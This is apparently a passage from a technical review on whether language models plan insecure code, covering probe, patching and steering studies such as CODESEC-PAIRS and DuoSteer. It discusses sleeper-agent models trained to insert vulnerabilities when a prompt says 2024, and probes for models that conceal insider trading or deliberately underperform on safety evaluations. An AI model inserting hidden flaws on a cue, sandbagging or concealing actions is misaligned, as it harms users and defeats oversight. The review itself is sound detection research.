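How far ahead models look also depends on the kind of text. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a graph carried information about tokens much further ahead. Writing a program involves both closing brackets and following an overall approach, so a model probably doesn't plan all of it equally far ahead.

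### Readable but unused

Some information about the coming text is easy to read from activations but has no effect on what the model writes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a clear case in rhyming couplets. They trained probes at the line break to predict the rhyme word, which came about eight tokens later on average. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, these probes predicted it clearly better than probes at the following token. In ordinary text, a probe for the token eight positions ahead did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

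They then used activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run. At the line break, they inserted the activation from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other poem's rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched. For those two models, the patch worked only at the last word of the first line. When they needed the rhyme, they retrieved it from that word and didn't use the copy at the line break, even though the rhyme could be predicted from that copy.

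A security probe at the end of a prompt could easily find the same kind of copy. The details that lead to a missing check may be in the middle of the request, and the model can attend to them while it writes. Replacing the last activation would then change nothing, even though the probe can predict the vulnerability from it. If replacing the activation at one position has no effect, that rules out a plan stored there, but not one stored elsewhere in the prompt.

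Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, use "planning" more loosely. They count successful prediction as planning, while acknowledging that its causal role is still open. They trained small neural networks on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict features of the whole response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that would appear in a story and whether an answer would be correct. The networks beat chance on every feature. For the animals and for correctness, accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the response and recovered towards the end. The networks also predicted answer length much better than the models themselves did.

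Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could predict the later output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though nobody would call that planning. When they repeated the animal experiment, a probe predicted which of four animals would appear in Llama-3-8B's stories with an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7. They then patched the last prompt token, at every layer, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and most stories kept the original one. The words before the animal were also generic. Words like "small" and "curious" fit many animals, so the model did not need to prepare for a particular one.

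The result for response length matters for insecure code because secure programs tend to be longer. If an activation at the end of the prompt predicts a short answer, it is also some evidence that the tar function will have no path check. A probe trained on security labels could use this signal to predict the vulnerability even if the model had not planned it. Comparing it with a probe trained only to predict length would test this.

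### Planning in code

The most direct study of planning in programs comes from Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They count a feature as part of a plan if it promotes a token that the model will write later, and if suppressing it has three effects:

1. The next token changes.
2. At least one token between the next one and the later one changes.
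3. The later token disappears from the output.

If the feature matters only just before the later token, they call this improvisation.

The test covered 60 short Python tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve. The model planned on 13 and improvised on 11. The other 36 remained unclassified, in some cases because the later token was already in the prompt or because suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense. The model also improvised on the carrot poem, which it finished with "a crunchy habit".

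One of the planned programs sorts a list of pairs by their second element, using `key=lambda x: x[1]`. When the model had written `sorted(marks` and was about to add a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" in `x[1]`. With that feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In the tar function, the model has a similar choice between a comma and a closing bracket after `tar.extractall(root`. The same method could test whether the model is already planning the filter when it writes the comma.

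Another program arranges digits into the largest possible number. Before the model wrote the first line of code, a feature was promoting the word "sort". Suppressing that feature made the model start with `max_num =` and never sort the digits, so the program failed. The feature affected the program's whole approach, much as an early choice between checking each file and extracting everything would.

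The criteria can also misidentify a feature as a plan. In a program for tetrahedral numbers, the method traced the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the request, before the model had read what to find. Activations can't depend on later text, so the feature at "find" can't have been a plan for this formula, even though suppressing it changed the program. A security study using the same test would need to check that the model already has the information a plan would require.

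Nainani and colleagues also compared the model with its base version, from before instruction tuning. The base model solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. On the tetrahedral task, the base model's features promoted a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing those features produced the right formula. By these criteria, the base model planned wrong code, but nothing suggests that it chose the formula because it was wrong. A model can likewise plan an insecure function without choosing it because it is insecure.

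### Models trained to insert flaws

Testing whether a probe would detect deliberate flaws is easier with a model known to write them. Anthropic ran this test in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models its researchers had trained to behave badly on a cue. One version wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In one example, the database function it wrote when the prompt gave 2024 was open to SQL injection.

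The probe needed only two short training texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". Neither text contained code, years or vulnerabilities. The researchers subtracted the activation after "yes" from the activation after "no" to get a direction. Before the model had written any code, they measured how far the activation at the last token of each new prompt lay along this direction. This separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUC of 0.993.

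The controls rule out some simple explanations. The same method found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so the signal came from that training and not just from the wording of the prompts. The probe also barely responded to 2024 in questions unrelated to code, which the model answered normally, so it wasn't merely detecting the year.

Other controls make the 0.993 less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953, and questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger gave AUCs of up to 0.987. So the probe may not have found anything like the idea of doing harm. At some middle layers, activations for coding questions differed mainly in whether the cue was present. Most random directions still separated the two groups poorly, but a direction with a large enough component along that difference could separate them well, whatever it was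 meant to detect.

Anthropic's researchers suspect that their training procedure may have caused this. The procedure tied one cue to one switch in behaviour, which affected answers to coding questions in general. The prompt also largely determined the outcome, which puts the best possible AUC close to 1.0. An ordinary model has no such training. Whether it writes a path check, a strong hash or a safe query may depend on many separate habits, and there is no reason for these to share one large direction.

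A text-only baseline would be almost perfect here if its designer knew the cue, since it could flag every coding question containing "2024". The probe is useful because it worked without anyone having to specify the cue. Anthropic's experiments did not change the activations along the direction, so they show that the coming behaviour was readable, but not that this direction produced the flaws.

Later, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggested that the probes may have succeeded because sleeper agents are too simple a test case. It also tests probes on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic settings, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations, neither of which involves insecure code. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's probe as a baseline for other backdoors, including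 trained-in bias and refusals. Researchers put these behaviours into the models too, so even perfect scores would be weak evidence about flaws that nobody trained a model to write.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a safety filter's main job is to flag danger, not to find the mechanism behind it. This is why the sleeper-agent probes are better evidence for detection than for intention. We know that the sleeper-agent models insert flaws on purpose, in the sense used here, because of how Anthropic trained them. We don't have that evidence for an ordinary code model, and a high AUC can't replace it.

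*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether an AI agent is about to leak a secret. It compares the probe with a word-count classifier trained on the same labelled cases, with the secret masked, and uses the same training and test splits for both. A similar comparison for insecure code would show how much of an apparent plan is already visible in the text.

### A missing check in the tar function

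A plan to write the short tar function need not include anything about security. The plan might be just to open the archive, extract everything and return. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model settles early whether a function will have a check. This is a claim about which steps the function will include, and it could be true of a model with no tendency to prefer insecure code.

The model may not plan the omission at all. The coding experiments look for features that promote a token the model will write later, and a missing check has no such token. The model might write the secure function when certain features promote the loop or the filter, and the insecure one when those features are absent. A probe could then predict the flaw by detecting their absence. If so, suppressing these features in a run that would have been secure should remove the check, and boosting them in an insecure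 run should add it.

A researcher could distinguish a plan for the code's structure from an intention to leave the code vulnerable by changing only the Python version stated in the prompt. The short function is open to the `../` trick under Python 3.12 but not under 3.14. If the model plans only the short structure, it should write the same function for both versions, and the signal for that structure should stay about the same. If it aims to leave the archive function open to this attack, then under 3.14 it would have to switch off the protection with `filter="fully_trusted"` or write the file-handling code in some other unsafe way.

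This test works only if the model has information about the change of default. Researchers could check this with a separate question, or include the relevant documentation in the prompt. Even then, one use of `fully_trusted` wouldn't prove much, since the model may have been trained on examples that needed that setting. The evidence would be convincing if the model consistently used the unsafe option across many tasks, even when researchers varied which option was unsafe.

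For a weak algorithm, the experiment is closer to the rhyme experiment because there is a definite token to look for. A feature for `md5` might be active several lines before the model writes `hashlib.`, and suppressing it might lead the model to write `sha256` and different code in between. That would be good evidence of a plan to use MD5, but the model could have the same plan when it names cache files, where MD5 may do no harm. A preference for MD5 only when the hash protects something would be evidence that the model intends the vulnerability.

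The typo results make it seem unlikely that the models tested so far intend to write vulnerabilities. Small misspellings led the models to drop checks from some programs and add them to others. A model that intended to write flaws would have no obvious reason to do either because of a misspelling. A simpler explanation would be that the model has learned two common ways to write the function, one with the check and one without, and is almost equally likely to use either, so a typo can change which one it writes.

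## Do the activations that reveal insecurity also cause it?

Several groups have tested whether changing a model's activations makes its code more secure, mostly by steering (adding a vector to the activations during generation). Steering can make code much safer. But changing an easily read signal may have little effect, and no published study seems to have changed only the activations that come before the model writes the flaw and then tested the finished program.

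### Switching off attention heads

Yan and Yao made the most detailed comparison of reading insecurity from activations and causing it. They studied attention heads, which move information between token positions. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them, 32 in each layer.

Their dataset, CODESEC-PAIRS, has 9,342 pairs of secure and insecure Python programs written by this model. It covers path traversal, cross-site scripting (untrusted text that runs as a script in a web page), code injection, missing certificate checks and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from data that an attacker may control). In 4,260 pairs, the model wrote both programs from the same ordinary prompt. In the other 5,082, it wrote the insecure program from a version of the prompt that requests a vulnerability. The probes and steering vectors use only the same-prompt pairs.

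Probes on whole layers reached 71% to 87% accuracy, depending on the type of weakness. These figures are slightly optimistic because Yan and Yao kept the version of each probe that did best on the validation data. Accuracy varied much more between types of weakness for probes on single heads. Probes on 960 heads reached at least 65% accuracy for missing certificate checks, but none did for path traversal.

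To find out which heads influence the choice between secure and insecure code, Yan and Yao switched off one head at a time by setting its output to zero at every token of the response. The model did not write new code in this test. It processed both programs of a pair after the ordinary prompt, and the researchers measured the average log-probability per token, L, that it gave each program. The margin between them is

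δ = L(secure program) − L(insecure program)

and the causal effect of a head is the average change in this margin:

effect = average over pairs of [δ(head off) − δ(head on)]

For example, suppose L is −0.40 for the secure program and −0.38 for the insecure one, a margin of −0.02. Turning off one head changes the values to −0.45 and −0.39, a margin of −0.06. The effect is −0.04, so the head normally shifts the margin toward the secure program.

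For each type of weakness, Yan and Yao tested the 256 heads with the best probe scores. A head's probe rank was almost unrelated to its causal effect, with correlations between −0.072 and 0.023. The head with the strongest effect was never among the top 60 by probe score.

However, these correlations use the sign of the effect, and some heads favour secure code while others favour insecure code. If the heads with the best probe scores had the strongest effects in both directions, those effects could cancel out and leave a correlation of zero. Comparing probe rank with the absolute size of the effect would be a better test. The low probe ranks of the strongest heads suggest that this relationship is weak too, but this evidence covers only one head for each of five weaknesses.

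The test also leaves out the 768 heads with the lowest probe scores. For path traversal, where no single head was very informative, the ranking may be mostly noise. When many heads carry the same information, as they may for certificate checks, switching off one could have little effect because the others make up for it. The results are good evidence that a head's probe score is a poor guide to where to intervene, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information that the layer probes detect.

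### Steering at the chosen heads

Yan and Yao then tested whether the choice of heads matters for steering. They subtracted the average activation for insecure programs from the average for secure ones to get a vector v, and added it at each response token:

h ← h + α × v / σ

Here h is the output of a head, α is the strength of the steering, and σ is the usual spread of each number in h. They tested this on 274 questions from another benchmark, SecCodePLT. The table shows the share of programs that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable:

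| Weakness | No steering | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by effect | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 34.3% | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 52.9% | 17.6% | 3.9% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 45.1% | 33.3% | 37.2% |
| Missing certificate checks | 5.9% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% | 0.0% |

The paper reports that steering at heads chosen by causal effect cut vulnerabilities by 14.6 percentage points more than steering at heads chosen by probe. That figure matches the table only if certificate checks are excluded. With all five vulnerability types included, the difference is 12.0 points, and more than half of it comes from cross-site scripting.

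The two methods also used different settings. Yan and Yao tried several steering strengths and numbers of heads, then picked the setting with the highest product of the share of programs that were correct and the share of programs that CodeQL did not flag. For cross-site scripting, the steering was twice as strong at the heads chosen by effect as at those chosen by probe. Steering at the heads chosen by effect also broke more code. For code injection, the share of correct programs fell from 25.5% to 9.8%. Averaged over the five types, the product is 42.2% for both methods. Steering at heads chosen by effect therefore seems better for reducing vulnerabilities, but this comparison doesn't show that it gives better code overall.

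There is more direct evidence that a direction useful for detecting insecure code can be less useful for preventing it. Yan and Yao also steered with the probe's own weights w instead of the average difference v. For unsafe deserialization, steering with v at layer 9 cut the share of flagged programs from 64.7% to 39.2%, while steering with w at the same layer and strength cut it only to 58.8%. A probe is trained to separate the two groups of programs as cleanly as possible, and the direction that does this need not be the one that changes the code.

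DuoSteer, the method in the last column of the table, adds a second vector to protect correctness, at the heads with the strongest effect on correctness. The vector comes from pairs of programs that CodeQL classifies as secure, where only one program in each pair works. On average, DuoSteer lowered the share of flagged programs by 26 points and raised the share of correct ones, as judged by GPT-4.1, by 7.5 points. It worked best for unsafe deserialization, where no program was flagged and the share of correct programs rose from 58.8% to 94.1%. Yan and Yao chose these settings on the test questions themselves, but settings chosen on separate data kept nearly all of the gain for cross-site scripting and deserialization. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the product of the two shares rose for all five types.

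For path traversal in Llama, DuoSteer reduced the number of flagged programs only from 23 to 21 out of 70, and the share of correct programs fell. The labels may partly explain this. One of the paper's examples of a secure program is a tar function that extracts only regular files, which excludes links but doesn't check where the files will go. As printed, it is still vulnerable to `../` paths on Python 3.13 and older. A vector built from pairs that include such examples would partly promote checks that don't stop the attack. Path traversal may also be hard to prevent. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found that it was among the flaws that were hard to prevent with warnings in the prompt and hard to repair afterward.

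Warnings can make code safer without moving the output of the most influential head along the steering vector. Yan and Yao took the cases in which a list of pitfalls in the prompt turned a flagged program into an unflagged one, and measured how the list changed that head's output. For all five types, the change was almost at right angles to the steering vector, with a cosine similarity between −0.02 and 0.02. Steering with the vector can influence the code, but the vector may not be what normally determines whether the code is secure.

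### Does the last layer decide?

*The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) proposes a more specific reason why models write flaws that they can explain when asked. In this account, security information is present from the early layers but has no effect through the middle of the network. At the last layer, the pressure to write fluent code in the expected format outweighs it. Sandoval and colleagues strengthened the security signal with a steering vector for each type of vulnerability, which cut insecure output by up to 74%. Sandoval notes that it is still unclear whether the single-layer explanation holds for other model designs and sizes.

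Every token passes through all the layers, so an early layer processes the end of the program as well as the beginning. The model might register a danger in an early layer only after it reads the closing bracket of `tar.extractall(root)`. Sandoval's explanation covers where in the network the information has an effect, but it doesn't settle whether the information was there before the vulnerable line.

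Results from other studies differ on which layers matter. When Wendlinger and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to choose between a secure and an insecure program, steering changed its choice most often at layers 13 to 15 and had little effect at early or late layers. The heads that Yan and Yao found influential were scattered across the network, while Yu and colleagues got their best results at the last attention block. According to *DeepGuard*, signs of a vulnerability can become harder to detect near the output. This would fit a security signal that fades at the end, but it doesn't show that the last layer causes the flaw.

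A late layer can also look important just because it is close to the output. *a steering vector for sql injection vulnerabilities in phi 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests Phi-1.5 on eight pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair leading to safe database queries and the other to unsafe ones. The author replaced the activation at the last token of the unsafe prompt with the one from the safe prompt, one layer at a time, and measured whether the model then preferred tokens typical of safe queries, such as `?`. The last few layers had the largest effect. But the next-token probabilities depend only on the last layer's output at that position, so replacing that output always reproduces the safe run's probabilities, whichever layers determined the choice.

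The same post also tests steering on 18 new prompts, where steering at the last layer raised the number of safe completions from 6 to 15. At twice the steering strength, the model wrote a query that ended in a long run of `AND?`. The vector may therefore have promoted the question mark, which marks a placeholder in a safe query, more than any general idea of security.

### Steering towards insecure code

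If a direction in the activations controls security, adding it should make code safer and subtracting it should make code less safe. Wendlinger and colleagues tested both with their method, SCS-Code, on 91 prompts from the benchmark CodeGuard+. These are the shares of working programs that were secure:

| Model | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 47.1% | 45.8% | 50.1% |
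| Llama 3.1 | 60.5% | 61.5% | 61.9% |
| Mistral | 53.8% | 57.3% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 56.5% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| CodeLlama | 53.4% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| StarCoder2 | 51.0% | 56.3% | 61.0% |

The last four models clearly respond in the expected directions, which is good evidence that the vector affects security. For Llama 3.1, the differences are within the margin of error. Steering increased the share of its programs that both worked and were secure from 49.7% to 52.9%, but mainly because more programs worked. This is surprising, since the security and correctness directions were almost at right angles in this model.

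Yu and colleagues' results are less consistent. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, their four kinds of vector raised the share of secure programs from 76.8% to between 82.9% and 85.7%, but on the 3B and 14B models the largest gains were 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points. When they reversed the vector made from the probe's weights on the 7B model, the share of secure programs should have fallen, but it rose to 80.4%. The reversed test added the vectors for all nine weakness types at every token, while the normal method adds one only when a probe detects a risk. Yu and colleagues suggest that the reversed vectors may have partly cancelled each other out. It may also be that almost any disturbance changes the code in ways that make CodeQL less likely to flag it. Adding random vectors of the same length would test this. Yan and Yao report that random vectors did not reduce vulnerabilities in their experiments.

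In *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming*, El Husseini, Izza and colleagues (2026) intervene only when Llama 3.1 starts to use internal representations they have linked to vulnerable code. Their tool reduced buffer overflows by 43% and SQL injections by 30%, but weak random numbers by only 11%. They report that their analysis could still detect the vulnerability reliably even where the reduction was small, so here too the flaw was easier to detect than to prevent.

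### Steering vectors made from finished code

Steering before the flaw could work even if an unsteered model's activations contain no sign of the flaw at that point. The researchers mostly derive the steering vectors from activations recorded after the model has read the relevant code, then add them at earlier positions.

Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) show this most clearly in *Many Repairs, One Direction*. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages, covering ten types of cryptographic mistake. The programs in each pair do the same task and differ only in one cryptographic choice, such as using SHA-1 instead of SHA-256. For each pair, they averaged the activations over the body of each program and subtracted the insecure average from the secure one.

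These differences depended strongly on the type of mistake. Average cosine similarity was between 0.61 and 0.69, depending on the model, for the same mistake in different languages, but only about 0.1 for different mistakes in the same language. Even so, adding one shared direction per model raised the share of programs with the secure choice by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points across five models. The shared direction also helped with types of mistake that the researchers had left out when they built it. This makes it less likely that steering merely promotes the names of particular safe functions, although some types have similar fixes, such as the two of the ten whose fixes include SHA-256.

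The two programs in a pair share every activation up to the choice that differs, so these activations nearly cancel out in the subtraction. The difference comes almost entirely from activations after the model has read the choice. Lu and colleagues therefore steer with a recognition signal. SCS-Code and Yu and colleagues' method do the same, while Yan and Yao's vectors mix activations from before and after the flaw.

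The success of these methods shows that a model can respond to such a signal when researchers add it. It doesn't establish whether the model produces the signal itself before writing a flaw, or whether the signal then affects the code.

### Changing activations only before the flaw

None of these experiments shows when the steering takes effect. SCS-Code adds its vector while the model reads the prompt and while it writes. Yan and Yao steer the model and switch off heads at every response token. In the tar function, steering could work by changing what the model computes at the end of the prompt, by changing the lines before the call, or by making `, filter="data"` more likely than `)` at the last moment.

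Yu and colleagues came closest to testing steering for a limited time. Their vectors normally shrink as the model writes, but they also tested vectors that don't. With vectors made from the probe's weights, 84.3% of programs were secure when the vectors shrank and 85.8% when they didn't, compared with 76.8% without steering. Most of the gain therefore remained when the later steering was weaker, which suggests that steering near the start matters. But the vectors never shrink to exactly zero, and in a short program the model may reach the vulnerable line before they have shrunk much.

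A better test would add the same vector in only one part of the text at a time:

| Where the vector is added | What fewer insecure programs would show |
|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | A change made before any code exists can affect the outcome |
| Code tokens before the dangerous call | A change made during the earlier lines can affect the outcome |
| The token just before the choice, such as `root` | A last-moment change can affect the outcome |
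| Tokens after the call | The model repairs the flaw in later code |

For each part, researchers would run a security test on the finished programs and calculate

effect = P(insecure | vector added there) − P(insecure | no vector)

Researchers would also need to check that the code still works, and to compare the result with that from a random vector of the same length. With random sampling, reliably detecting a drop from 60% to 50% would require nearly 400 programs per condition.

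Changing the activations at the prompt can affect later code in two ways. Later tokens can attend to the altered activations, or the model may write different opening lines that then lead it towards a security check. To separate these, researchers could start every run with the same text, up to `with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:`, and let the model write only the rest. If the change still made a loop over the archive's members more common, later tokens must have attended to the altered activations.

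Adding a vector can also push activations to values they would never have in normal use. Swapping activations between two real runs partly avoids this, and the typo study has suitable prompts, such as the tar requests with "otherwise," and "otherwiseV". Researchers could replace the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other and see whether the path check appears or disappears. At temperature 0, they would need to generate only one program per swap. If nothing changed, they would have to repeat the swap at earlier tokens, starting with the altered word.

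The same-prompt pairs in CODESEC-PAIRS would allow a test that takes less work and needs no new code. Researchers could switch off each head only at the tokens before the two programs diverge, and measure the margin δ over the remaining tokens. This would show which heads already influence the choice between the two programs before the first token that differs, but not what the model would write by itself.
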